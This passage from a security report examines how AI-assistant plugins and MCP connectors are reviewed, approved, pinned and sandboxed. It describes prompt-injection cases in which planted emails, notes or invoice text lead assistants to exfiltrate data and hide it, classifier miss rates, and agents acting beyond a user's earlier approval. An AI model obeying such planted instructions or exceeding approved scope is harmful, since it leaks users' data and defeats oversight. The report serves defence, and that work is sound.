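| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In one scenario, a user allows an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text causes the assistant to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and filename look right. The most detailed prompt also shows that the file was built from raw invoice rows, which lets the user spot the problem.

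Better prompts take longer to answer. At these speeds, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the consequences. People would probably be less alert in real use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. The advantage of the last version over the log is uncertain because the study was small and the estimated range includes the possibility of no difference.

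An approval prompt shows only what the host is about to send, so even one that displayed the request exactly would not have revealed the extra recipient in the Postmark case.

#### Remembering a limited approval

Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, a system that records the files, recipients and type of action a user has approved. After the user approves a search in one folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search elsewhere requires a new one. In their study, ConLeash automatically allowed 41.9% of tool calls, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts.

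They also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while ordinary "Always allow" settings caught none because they don't check the details of a call. Going beyond an approval is not always harmful, and the researchers defined the limits of each approval themselves. ConLeash also relies on a language model to interpret each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average.

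#### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier model to decide which actions to block. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without this check. For most other actions, the classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes the classifier less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or a planted instruction.

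A quick first check is set to block too much, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the two together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. Claude returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

How many dangerous actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test:

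| What the test contained | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| Attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
| The 1,053 planted commands from the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far | 17% |
| Risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios | 81% |
| The 291 actions beyond an earlier approval | 98% |

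Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test that produced the 81% figure. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The 98% figure comes from the ConLeash comparison and mostly reflects a difference in purpose. Auto mode checks for actions that seem dangerous in themselves, such as deleting a remote branch, and does not track which folders a user has approved.

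The 17% figure is the most relevant to an agent's own mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

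The tester study still suggests that the classifier does better than a typical person clicking through prompts. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Another 110 got past both. A person reviewing every command after the classifier would therefore have added little, although someone who saw only a few difficult cases might pay closer attention.

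Users give up some control in return, because they no longer see most actions in advance and may not know why the classifier allowed one. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

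## What does a security review of a plugin examine?

A reviewer can spend days examining a whole plugin before anyone connects an account to it, while a user reading an approval prompt has a few seconds to judge one action. When OpenAI and Anthropic check plugins for their directories, they mostly look at who published the plugin, how the developer describes its tools and whether the tools work. Neither company's published criteria mention reading a remote server's source code. An organization that wants to connect private data therefore needs to do its own review.

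### OpenAI's first review

The developer starts by proving who they are, as an individual or a business. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the steps that follow:

1. The developer uploads the package as a ZIP file.
2. If the plugin uses an MCP server, the developer proves control of its domain. OpenAI supplies a token, and the developer publishes it at a set address on the server's domain or an eligible parent domain.
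3. Automated scans check the listing details, the skills and the server's tools. The developer must fix setup and validation errors, but may send other findings to the review team.
4. For a plugin with an MCP server, the developer provides a test account if sign-in is required, five cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video of the plugin at work.
5. The review team decides, and the developer can appeal by email.

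OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* is vaguer about the last stage. It says the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so the amount of human review may vary.

The developer writes all eight test cases. OpenAI's documentation includes an example set for an imaginary plugin that can search and read notes. In the three negative cases, the user asks the plugin to transfer $100, delete all their notes, and show notes from a workspace they can't access. The plugin has no tool for payments or deletion, so the first two cases barely test its security, but the third tests access control. No case includes a note with planted instructions, although that is the obvious way to attack a plugin that reads notes.

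Eight cases are also too few to reliably find occasional faults. If a plugin fails on 5% of requests and the tests are independent, it has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of passing all eight.

### Anthropic's two labels

Anthropic scans each submitted connector for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it as "Community". It may then select connectors that look highly useful for a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Because Anthropic selects for usefulness, a connector with broad powers but few users could stay at the Community level. Connectors at both levels must meet the same criteria, and their tools run in the same way.

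In July 2026, Anthropic's *Connectors directory* described Verified connectors as reviewed for "security, reliability, and compatibility". A functional test is better suited to checking reliability and compatibility than security. The Postmark connector that secretly copied its users' mail would probably have passed a functional test, because each email still reached the right person.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
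|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Verified individual or business | Organization with a Team or Enterprise account and verified contact details |
| Domain | The developer publishes a token to prove control | The developer must own or control it, but the directory requires no such proof |
| Test material | Test account if needed, eight cases and a video | Test account and at least three working examples |
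| Human check | The review team tests the plugin | Functional test of each tool, for Verified listings |
| Reading a remote server's code | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### What the rules forbid

Web services use some request methods, such as GET, to read data and others, such as POST and DELETE, to change it. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both kinds, even if its description explains which requests are safe. A developer with one general `api_request` tool must split it into a read-only tool and one or more write tools.

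The split matters because a host applies labels and approval settings to whole tools. If one tool can both list orders and cancel them, the host must either ask the user to approve every lookup or allow cancellations without approval. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also ban a generic tool that finds and runs operations the developer has not listed separately. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve one tool without seeing everything it lets the model do.

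Both companies also restrict what developers may write in tool descriptions. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools, or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. OpenAI forbids text that steers the model toward one plugin over another, a practice that was a problem in the 2023 store. It also objects to tool names such as `pick_me` and `best`.

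Other rules limit the data that plugins handle. OpenAI bars them from collecting payment card data, protected health information, government identity numbers and passwords. A plugin can also fail review if it returns personal data that its privacy policy doesn't mention. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy forbids extracting data from Claude's memory or a user's chat history. Both directories refuse plugins that transfer money.

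OpenAI won't approve a plugin that is mainly an unofficial connector to someone else's service. Anthropic requires developers to use their own programming interfaces or ones they have a legitimate right to pass requests to. Rules like these would have hindered the criminals who published a modified Oura Ring server if they had submitted it to either directory. They also keep out honest volunteers who build connectors for services that offer none.

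The most common reason for rejection is a missing tool label. In April 2026, Anthropic told developers that missing labels accounted for 30% of rejections. A scan can detect a missing label, but deciding whether a label is true requires knowing what the tool does. The 30% figure doesn't show how many malicious connectors the reviewers caught or missed.

### Do reviewers read the code?

When OpenAI scans an MCP server, it stores the tool names, descriptions, input formats and labels. It tells developers that it keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation" (OpenAI). Calls still go to the developer's live server. Reviewers can watch how that server responds to a test account, but the responses don't show whether it also sends the data elsewhere.

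A skill's instructions and scripts are inside its ZIP file, and OpenAI scans them automatically. Anthropic's policy requires local servers to use reasonably current versions of the libraries they include, which a reviewer could check by opening the package. The policy has no matching requirement for remote servers.

Either company may inspect more than it publishes. But even a reviewer who read a remote server's code would have to trust the operator to run the same code. Users can also bypass the directories. *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, cites Claude Code documentation in which Anthropic says it does not manage or audit the MCP servers users configure there.

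### Do marketplaces catch bad submissions?

As part of its April 2026 research on MCP's local transport, OX Security submitted what it calls a "malicious trial balloon" to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, the company's summary for security managers, says that the nine did so with no review and that only GitHub's registry blocked the submission, which leaves the outcome at one marketplace unexplained.

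The announcement and the summary name only one of the 11 marketplaces, GitHub's, so the result can't be used to judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory. The group is also small and hand-picked, and the count gives a marketplace with ten users the same weight as one with a million. Some of the marketplaces may never have promised to review anything.

GitHub may have succeeded more by limiting which publishers it accepts than by finding problems in their code. Its registry held only about 65 servers in January 2026, according to Descope, which sells login software. A directory that accepts a few well-known publishers can reject an unknown one without finding anything wrong with the code. This works, but it doesn't scale to the thousands of servers in open registries. OX recommends GitHub's registry to users, which is reasonable advice for anyone whose tools are in it.

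The trial does show that a listing alone is poor evidence of a review. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about registries and also found ways to abuse legitimate listings. The registry mcp.so could leak server owners' tokens, which would let an attacker add malicious content to a legitimate server. A listing can also stay up after the GitHub account that hosts the code is gone.

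Publisher checks can fail too. The official MCP Registry lets developers list container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. The registry confirms ownership by looking for a label inside the image. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that before version 1.7.9 the registry skipped this check and accepted the listing if the site storing the image returned a "too many requests" error. A publisher could therefore claim an image they did not control. It would have been safer to refuse the listing until the registry could check the label.

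### How an organization can do its own review

The NSA's May 2026 guidance makes nine recommendations for organizations that use MCP. It covers most of what a reviewer needs, but not in the order a reviewer would work. It makes sense to start with questions that can be answered in a conversation, because the answers may rule out a plugin before anyone tests it.

#### Purpose, data and permissions

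A security review first establishes what the plugin is for and who is responsible for it. Reviewers can't tell which permissions are excessive without knowing the plugin's specific task. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that a developer deploys without restrictions and someone later adapts to process sensitive data about people at a location. If the approved purpose is on record, the owner can insist on a new review before such a change. The agency also recommends scanning the organization's network for unapproved MCP servers, because the security team can't review plugins it doesn't know about.

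Next, the reviewer traces where data goes. In Claude's apps, requests to a remote connector come from Anthropic's cloud, even when the person is using a desktop app. Anthropic also says that its telemetry includes everything passed to a tool and everything the server returns. The reviewer therefore has to consider at least two companies, the one that operates the connector and the one that operates the host app.

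The NSA prefers a local server for private data. This can keep data off a connector vendor's machines, but the results still go to whichever company runs the model. A local server may also have all the user's privileges, so this advice is safe only when combined with the agency's recommendation to run tools in a sandbox and deny them any files and networks they don't need.

The reviewer can then compare the permissions the plugin requests with its purpose, checking those permissions in the outside service's own settings rather than in the plugin's description.

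#### Publisher, code and dependencies

The NSA advises choosing projects that are still actively maintained, since many popular MCP servers no longer are. OX Security suggests treating an open-source project as high-risk if it takes more than 30 days to respond to a critical problem. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but a reviewer can check a project's past response times because they are public.

The NSA recommends that an organization apply its strictest audit to the code if it is available. For a local server, Penligent suggests checking whether a user, a web request or the model itself can change the command that starts the server, and whether that command points to a folder whose contents change when someone downloads new code. It also suggests checking whether the server can read passwords from its environment.

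Penligent also describes a flaw in DocsGPT, a tool for searching documents, that a reviewer would have missed by trying only the options on the screen. The menus offered only web connections, but the server accepted an altered request that selected a local connection and included a command to run. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

The reviewer should also record the package's exact name, its version and the libraries it uses. The NSA warns that some hosts look up tools by name, so an attacker can publish a tool with the same name and have the host load it instead. A list of installed servers and their versions lets the organization find affected machines quickly when someone discovers a flaw.

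The same applies to the reviewer's own tools. Anthropic asks developers to test connectors with a program called MCP Inspector. Versions before 0.14.1 let an attacker run commands through it because one part of the program accepted requests without authentication.

#### Tool descriptions and hostile input

A reviewer should read the complete tool list as the model receives it, including any text that a settings page hides, and check that each description matches what the tool does when called. The reviewer should then test each tool with missing, oversized and out-of-range values, as the NSA recommends, and afterward plant instructions in every field an outsider can write to.

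OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, lists prompt injection as LLM01 in its list of risks for language-model applications. According to Penligent's summary of the entry, the possible harm depends on how much the system can do and which tools it can reach. Reviewers should therefore run these tests with the same host, model and other connectors that employees will use.

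The NSA also recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted and scanning it for forbidden keywords and signs of injection. Keyword scans are easy to run, but an attacker can evade them by rephrasing an instruction. The agency cautions that proxies for inspecting MCP traffic are still at an early stage.

It also recommends signing messages and giving them an expiry time, following OWASP's standard for managing login sessions. This would let the recipient detect messages that someone had altered or sent again later. Like token binding, it wouldn't stop prompt injection. The software at both ends must support signing, so the buyer of an ordinary connector may be unable to add it.

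#### Outbound connections, logs and removal

Running the plugin in a test environment shows which addresses it contacts. The organization can then use a filtering proxy to allow only the addresses the plugin needs. For a remote connector, the test and the proxy cover only the connection to the vendor.

The NSA recommends logging every tool call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It also suggests storing, where practical, a cryptographic hash of the result, a short fingerprint that can later show whether a saved copy has changed. The simplest way to test the logs is to make a call and ask someone else to reconstruct it from them. Detailed logs contain private data, so the reviewer must also decide who may read them.

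Finally, a review examines how to remove the plugin. When a user disconnects a connector, Anthropic deletes the tokens it holds, but the service still accepts them until they expire. A rehearsal of the removal should therefore include revoking access at the service and confirming that the old token no longer works. The organization may also need to ask the vendor to delete any stored data.

### A worked review

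Suppose a furniture wholesaler wants its 12 salespeople to be able to ask an assistant about stock and deliveries. A developer in the company suggests StockDesk, an imaginary open-source connector for PostgreSQL databases. It would run on a machine inside the company's network and offer three tools:

```
get_order(order_id)          looks up one order
run_query(sql)               runs any statement the model writes
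export_results(sql, url)     sends a query's results to a web address
```

The reviewer works through the ten steps and records these findings.

| Step | Finding | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Staff need stock levels and delivery dates; the sales manager agrees to be the owner | Any other use needs a new review |
| Data flows | Query results go to the model's provider, and the tables include bank details | Create two views without bank or contact details |
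| Permissions | The installation guide asks for an administrator's role | Use a read-only role limited to those views |
| Publisher and code | The project is active, but anyone on the network can call the server | Require a login |
| Dependencies | Four of its 31 libraries are unpinned | Fix the versions of all 31 |
| Tool descriptions | One tells the model to call `run_query` before any other tool | Delete that instruction |
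| Hostile-input tests | A planted delivery note leads the assistant to export every order in 3 of 20 runs | Remove `export_results` and leave delivery notes out of the views |
| Outbound connections | The server sends the text of each query to its developer | Block every destination except the database and the host |
| Logs | They show the tool's name, but not the user or the query | Record both, and restrict who can read them |
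| Removal | Disconnecting the assistant leaves the database role active | Write and rehearse a procedure that disables the role |

The company should reject StockDesk as published but can approve a modified version. After making the changes, the reviewer repeats the planted-note test by putting the same text in a product description, and the attack fails in all 20 runs. That alone is weak evidence, since 20 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The stronger reason for approval is that the connector no longer has a tool for sending data out, and the firewall blocks other destinations.

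`run_query` can stay, because the new role can only read two views with no personal contact or bank details. Without it, the salespeople couldn't ask which products are likely to run out next week. The company should set a time limit on queries so that a badly written one doesn't slow down the live database.

Another condition of the approval is that nobody may use StockDesk in a session that includes email or web browsing, since either could supply both hostile text and a way to send data out. If the sales team needs to email delivery dates to customers, someone must read each message in full and approve it before it is sent, or the company should use a separate assistant for email.

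Because of these restrictions, salespeople must look up phone numbers and delivery notes elsewhere. The company also has its own modified copy of StockDesk, so someone must add the project's future security fixes to it. If nobody is willing to do that, the company should either persuade StockDesk's maintainers to adopt its changes or reject the connector. A small tool that runs a few fixed queries might then be easier to maintain.

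### Who is responsible when a reviewed plugin causes harm?

The directories' rules place most duties on developers. Developers submitting to OpenAI must confirm that the plugin complies with its policies and follow their own published privacy policy. Anthropic requires developers to provide a contact for security concerns and to fix problems within "reasonable timeframes", but sets no number of days. It also makes connector owners responsible for limiting excessive traffic and handling users' requests under data protection law.

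OpenAI investigates reports of harmful plugins in its directory and can remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice. This protects users from plugins that turn out to be dangerous, but a company could suddenly lose a tool it depends on. The owner should know how staff would work without it.

The organization that installs a plugin is responsible for the access it grants. A directory's reviewers don't know that the wholesaler's tables include bank details, and they can't stop an administrator from connecting StockDesk with full rights. Where the directory's rules are vague, such as on how quickly a vendor must fix a flaw or report a breach, the organization can ask the vendor to commit to specific terms in a contract.

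Some vendors also have a legal duty to report attacks. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with the duty starting on September 11, 2026. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users.

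The Act clearly covers a company that sells a downloadable connector in the EU. It also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but it may not cover a hosted service that isn't part of any product. People who share free code with no commercial purpose are generally exempt. Most of the Act's requirements for secure design don't apply until December 11, 2027.

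## Does a review stay valid after a plugin is approved?

A review applies only to the version of a plugin that the reviewer examined. The furniture wholesaler runs its own copy of StockDesk, so nothing changes until someone there installs an update. With many other plugins, an outsider can change something important after approval while the name and listing stay the same.

| What can change | How it happens | Can the user see it? | Can a directory see it? |
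|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The server's operator sends new text | Only if the host saves the old text and shows the difference | Yes, if it fetches the tool list again |
| Package code | The developer publishes a new release | Yes, by comparing the installed files | Yes, if it examines each release |
| Program on a remote server | The operator installs new code | No | No, apart from how the server responds to tests |
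| Owner of a repository or domain | A sale, a stolen account or an expired registration | Rarely | Only if it checks ownership again |

A change of owner can lead to all the other changes. Whoever takes over a repository can publish new code to its existing users, and whoever takes over a server's domain controls both the program that runs there and the tool descriptions it sends.

### How often listings change

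In a census of the public MCP registry, Kraishan also measured silent drift by comparing consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Kraishan compared each server's registry description, the packages it names and its web addresses.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in these fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
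| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Move to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if a listing's identifiers stay the same but its meaning or destination changes. Every rewritten description counts, and about nine in ten servers with a silent change had at least one rewritten description. Much of the 40.6% could therefore be corrected typos and clearer wording.

These descriptions are also different from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census can't show how often tools changed. A server could change every tool description without publishing a new version and still appear unchanged in the census.

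The 370 hostname changes matter more for security, because the user's data then goes to a different address, and MCP does not notify hosts that already use the server. Only servers with a remote address can change hostname, and about 36% of all version records in the registry include one. If the same is true of these 8,900 servers, roughly one in nine of those with a remote address changed hostname.

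Kraishan expects most of the moves to be routine, such as a developer switching hosting companies. But neither the registry nor the host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Among the servers that changed at all, the median time from first publication to first change was 0 days. A developer who corrects a mistake an hour after publishing adds a 0 to the data. The figure therefore shows that new listings are unstable, but not how long a review of an established server stays accurate. Kraishan concludes that a check at installation would typically be out of date by the end of the day, which goes too far because the study measured time from publication, not installation.

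Servers with silent changes were also more likely to have high-severity findings, but this is only a correlation. Kraishan suggests that loose development practices may lead to both, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code. A changed listing is a reason to review the server again, but it isn't evidence of a flaw.

### Pinning a version

The usual way to keep a reviewed package from changing is to pin it, which means the person who approves the plugin records an exact version and the host installs only that one. A version number such as 1.4.2 can be a weak pin, since some systems let a publisher attach the same number to different files. A hash is stronger because it is calculated from the files' contents. Git, the system most developers use to track code, gives every saved snapshot a 40-character hash, and changing one letter in any file produces a different hash.

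Without a pin, a new installation gets whatever the developer published most recently. Red Hat (2026) warns in its advice on securing Claude Code plugins that a single malicious change then reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Pinning could have kept users of the Postmark connector on a version before 1.0.16, which added the hidden recipient. It could also have kept early users of the Paperclip skills on the harmless copies from July 5.

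But a pinned plugin doesn't receive security fixes either. Someone has to review each new release and move the pin, and until then users keep any flaws in the old version.

A pin also covers only the files in the package. Cherny's altered GIF skill could download a script when it ran, so the skill's hash would have stayed the same no matter what the script contained. If a plugin connects to a remote server, the pin fixes the server's address but not the program running there.

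### How Plugin4Shell defeated pinning

On September 17, 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pins. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that each agent requested the reviewed version but never checked that it had received that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would then install that code and report it as the pinned version.

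To fix this, the agent checks the downloaded plugin against the pin and stops if they don't match. Constantin describes this as a one-line fix.

AIR told the four vendors about the flaw in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares the company's account with the vendors' own release notes and documentation:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on June 16; the release notes don't mention it |
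| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; the list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No sign of a fix as of September 27 |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

GitHub's documentation had said that later changes to a repository's branches would not affect pinned Copilot plugins, but the flaw broke that guarantee. As of September 18, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, according to Digital Matters. The flaw also had no CVE number, the identifier that many companies use to track known flaws. A security team that relied on advisories and CVE numbers would have had no prompt to install the updates.

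AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, the post that announced the flaw, calls the attack "zero-click" and says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. However, an attacker must first control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a German-language blog post, adds that the attack works without a click only if automatic updates are on. The "millions" figure covers all agents that had the flaw, whether or not anyone attacked them.

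AIR Security also has a commercial interest, since it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and its post says customers using them were not affected. But OpenAI's public list of changes for Codex supports the central finding, because it includes the check that had been missing.

### Hijacked repositories and expired domains

Someone else can take control of a repository without any sign of it in the plugin's listing. AIR says that repository takeovers affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. In its summary, AIR calls the skills "hijacked", but doesn't separate takeovers by criminals from any that its own researchers carried out or showed to be possible. The numbers are therefore better evidence of how many skills and agents were exposed than of how many people an attacker harmed.

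Abandoned repositories are common. When Kraishan tried to collect source code, 2,548 servers pointed to repositories that no longer resolved, about 15% of those that listed a usable GitHub address. Some owners may have made their code private. But if a developer has deleted their account and someone else registers the same name, that person can publish code at the address in the old listing.

Web domains have a similar weakness. OX Security collected 15,465 server listings from five MCP registries, which contained 5,095 different hostnames. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX contributed to The Hacker News, reports that about 117 of the hostnames (2.3%) no longer resolved. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

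A buyer of the domain would receive requests from every assistant still set up to use the old server. Those requests could include access tokens, and the buyer could reply with instructions to the model. Encryption would not reveal the change of ownership, because the buyer can get a valid certificate for the domain. Binding tokens to one server would not keep them from the buyer either, because the buyer's server would have the same address.

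Six of 5,095 hostnames is a very small share, and servers that have stopped working probably have few active users. The finding matters mainly because the attack is so cheap and the listings were still up.

### What different checks catch

#### Daily scans

OpenAI scans the remote server of each published plugin once a day. If a tool's definition has changed and passes the automated checks, the new definition goes live without another submission. If the checks flag a problem, OpenAI keeps the earlier definition live. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. OpenAI evaluates each tool separately, so a flagged change to one doesn't have to delay updates to the others.

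Other changes take more work. A developer who edits a bundled skill must upload a new ZIP file, which goes through its own checks and review. A developer who wants to move an MCP server to a new web address must contact OpenAI support.

Daily scans could catch a swapped tool description like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, because the new text would have to pass the scan before it reached the model. But the scanner might not flag a subtle rewrite, which could then pass without any person reading it.

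While OpenAI holds back a new definition, it asks the developer to keep the live server compatible with the old definition. But a dishonest developer can change what the server does without changing the definition.

The Hacker News' *WordPress Adds Automated Plugin Reviews to Block High-Risk Updates Before Distribution* (2026) reports that WordPress, the website software, announced automatic reviews of plugin releases in September 2026. The reviews block high-risk updates before distribution. WordPress distributes the plugins' code, so its scanner can examine the files that will run on people's websites. OpenAI can do the same for skills, but not for a program on someone else's server.

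#### Signed releases

A digital signature shows who approved a release. The developer signs the files with a private key, and the host checks the signature with a matching public key that it already trusts. If someone without the private key alters the files, the check fails.

This could have helped in an attack on October 29, 2026. For about 11 hours, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code add-on under Anthropic's verified account. Cursor installs updates automatically by default, and the malicious code ran as soon as the add-on loaded. It sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote access, but that step failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

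Cursor said the attack affected at most 5,000 users, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a digest of the company's notice and press reports. Updating to the next version did not remove the settings the malware had already installed. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published. As of November 2, neither company had explained how this happened.

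If the employee's description is right, a signature could have exposed the tampered copies, provided that Anthropic had kept its private key outside the marketplace and Cursor's editor had rejected any release without a valid signature. A verified account was not enough, because it showed only whose name was on the upload.

Signatures don't protect users from a plugin's developer. The developer of the Postmark connector could have signed the malicious version just like any other version. Signatures also help little after a project is sold if the new owner gets the signing key.

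#### Renewed consent

Kraishan recommends asking users for consent again when a server moves to a different hostname. The census found 441 such moves by 370 servers over about 11 months, or one move for every 20 servers. At that rate, someone with ten connectors would see a prompt about every two years, which is rare enough that they might read it. Asking again after every rewritten registry description would produce about 11 times as many prompts.

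The user would still have to judge whether a move was legitimate, and two web addresses provide little evidence for that. A directory's staff can ask the developer to explain the move, so OpenAI's requirement to contact support may work better than a prompt.

Neither approach would detect that someone had bought an expired domain, because the hostname stays the same. An operator can also move a server to another country without changing its hostname. The Hacker News article gives the example of a server that starts at a US address and later sends its traffic elsewhere.

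#### Recorded tool definitions

Kraishan also wants the registry to store the tool definitions for each version and publish the differences in machine-readable form. A host could then compare a server's current tools with the reviewed ones. This would reveal a rewritten description, a new tool or an extra argument, even if the new wording looked harmless to a scanner.

A host could do much of this without the registry. When the user approves a connector, the host could save a hash of each tool definition, then ask for approval again if a definition changes. This method accepts whatever the server sends first, so it can't detect a tool description that is malicious from the start.

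Some differences would be legitimate. A server's tools can vary with the user's credentials, so the host would need a separate record for each account and set of permissions. Developers also improve tool descriptions, and someone would have to decide which changes need another review.

### When the description stays the same but the program changes

Suppose the company behind the `search_notes` tool changes its program so that it still returns the right notes but also sends every query to an advertising firm. The tool's name, description, arguments and web address stay the same.

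None of the checks above would detect this. OpenAI's daily scan would find the same definition, and so would a host that compared it with a saved hash. The user would not be asked for consent again, because the hostname has not changed. A signature on the plugin's package would still be valid, because the package contains the server's address rather than its code.

Repeating the original tests wouldn't help, because the answers would be the same. The program could also treat the reviewer's account differently from everyone else's. Published source code doesn't help either, since the operator may be running different code.

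A reviewer can test for leaks by putting a unique web address in a dummy note and watching whether anyone opens it. A visit from an unexpected source would suggest that the note went somewhere it shouldn't have. If nobody visits, the reviewer learns very little, because someone could have copied the note without opening the address.

Some cloud hardware can produce a signed statement of which program it has loaded. If the vendor also published the code, a customer could check that the loaded program matched it. The customer would then know which program is running, but that program might still pass data to a second service that the customer can't inspect.

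If the vendor allows it, an organization can run the server itself from a reviewed and pinned copy. The organization then controls when the code changes, but has to install security fixes itself. If only the vendor can run the server, the risk depends partly on what data the vendor can already access. A mail provider that runs a connector for its own service can already read the mailbox, while an unrelated company running the same connector would gain access to mail it could not otherwise see.

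## What limits the damage when review and approval fail?

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, search a folder of documents through a local MCP server, and send messages. A stranger sends the user an email containing instructions for the assistant to find a file of passwords and send it to an outside address. The model follows the instructions, and the user, tired of approval prompts, approves both steps. The passwords now stay private only if something other than the model or the user stops the transfer.

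### Isolation

#### Sandboxes for local servers

Without a sandbox, a local MCP server can open any file that the user can. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) adds that approving a tool doesn't limit which folders it can open. If the model supplies the path to the password file and the server doesn't check the path, the server will return the passwords.

A sandbox makes the operating system block requests that the sandbox's rules forbid, whatever the server's code does. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine with read-only files, except in folders where it needs to write. The server should be able to reach only approved network addresses and should inherit none of the computer's credentials. Limits on processor time, memory and disk space stop a faulty server from using up the computer's resources.

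Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, explains that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Sandboxing adds little delay. *AgentBound* (2025) measured an extra 150 to 300 milliseconds when starting a sandboxed MCP server on a Mac, and up to 400 on Debian Linux. After startup, each operation took less than a millisecond longer. Setup is the larger burden, since someone has to work out which folders and addresses each server needs. Sandboxing can save time by reducing permission prompts. Anthropic reports an 84% reduction in internal use, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing stopped.

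A sandbox confines only the code inside it. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's sandbox covers the bash tool, which runs shell commands. It may not confine a local MCP server.

#### Lists of permitted addresses

A list of permitted network addresses stops code from contacting an attacker's server directly, but not from sending data through a service on the list. The email assistant has to reach its mail provider, so the code can email the passwords to the attacker.

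InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes in Anthropic's own products led the company to revise its designs. The earlier demonstration that uploaded a past chat through Anthropic's Files API also used a permitted route.

ChatGPT plugins are only partly isolated. The part that appears on screen runs in a confined browser frame, which can contact only the addresses its developer has declared. According to OpenAI, that list doesn't restrict requests made by another web page embedded in the frame. The developer's server runs outside the frame, so it could send copies of a user's notes anywhere its hosting allows.

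#### Separate contexts for separate extensions

Even when each extension's code is sandboxed, one extension can influence another through the model, which reads text from all of them. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design that separates the text as well. Each extension gets its own instance of the model and its own context. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses which extensions to use and passes messages between them. Extensions can't contact each other directly, and the user has to approve their exchanges.

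In one test, a planted email contained instructions for the model to take a sensitive document from Google Drive, send it out, and delete both emails to hide the theft. The attack worked on an ordinary system but failed in IsolateGPT, where the email app couldn't reach Drive without the user's consent.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark. On average, 20.2% succeeded against the ordinary system. IsolateGPT showed a permission request in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning, and those attacks would succeed if the user clicked "allow". The design therefore results in fewer and better permission requests, but it still relies on users to refuse the harmful ones.

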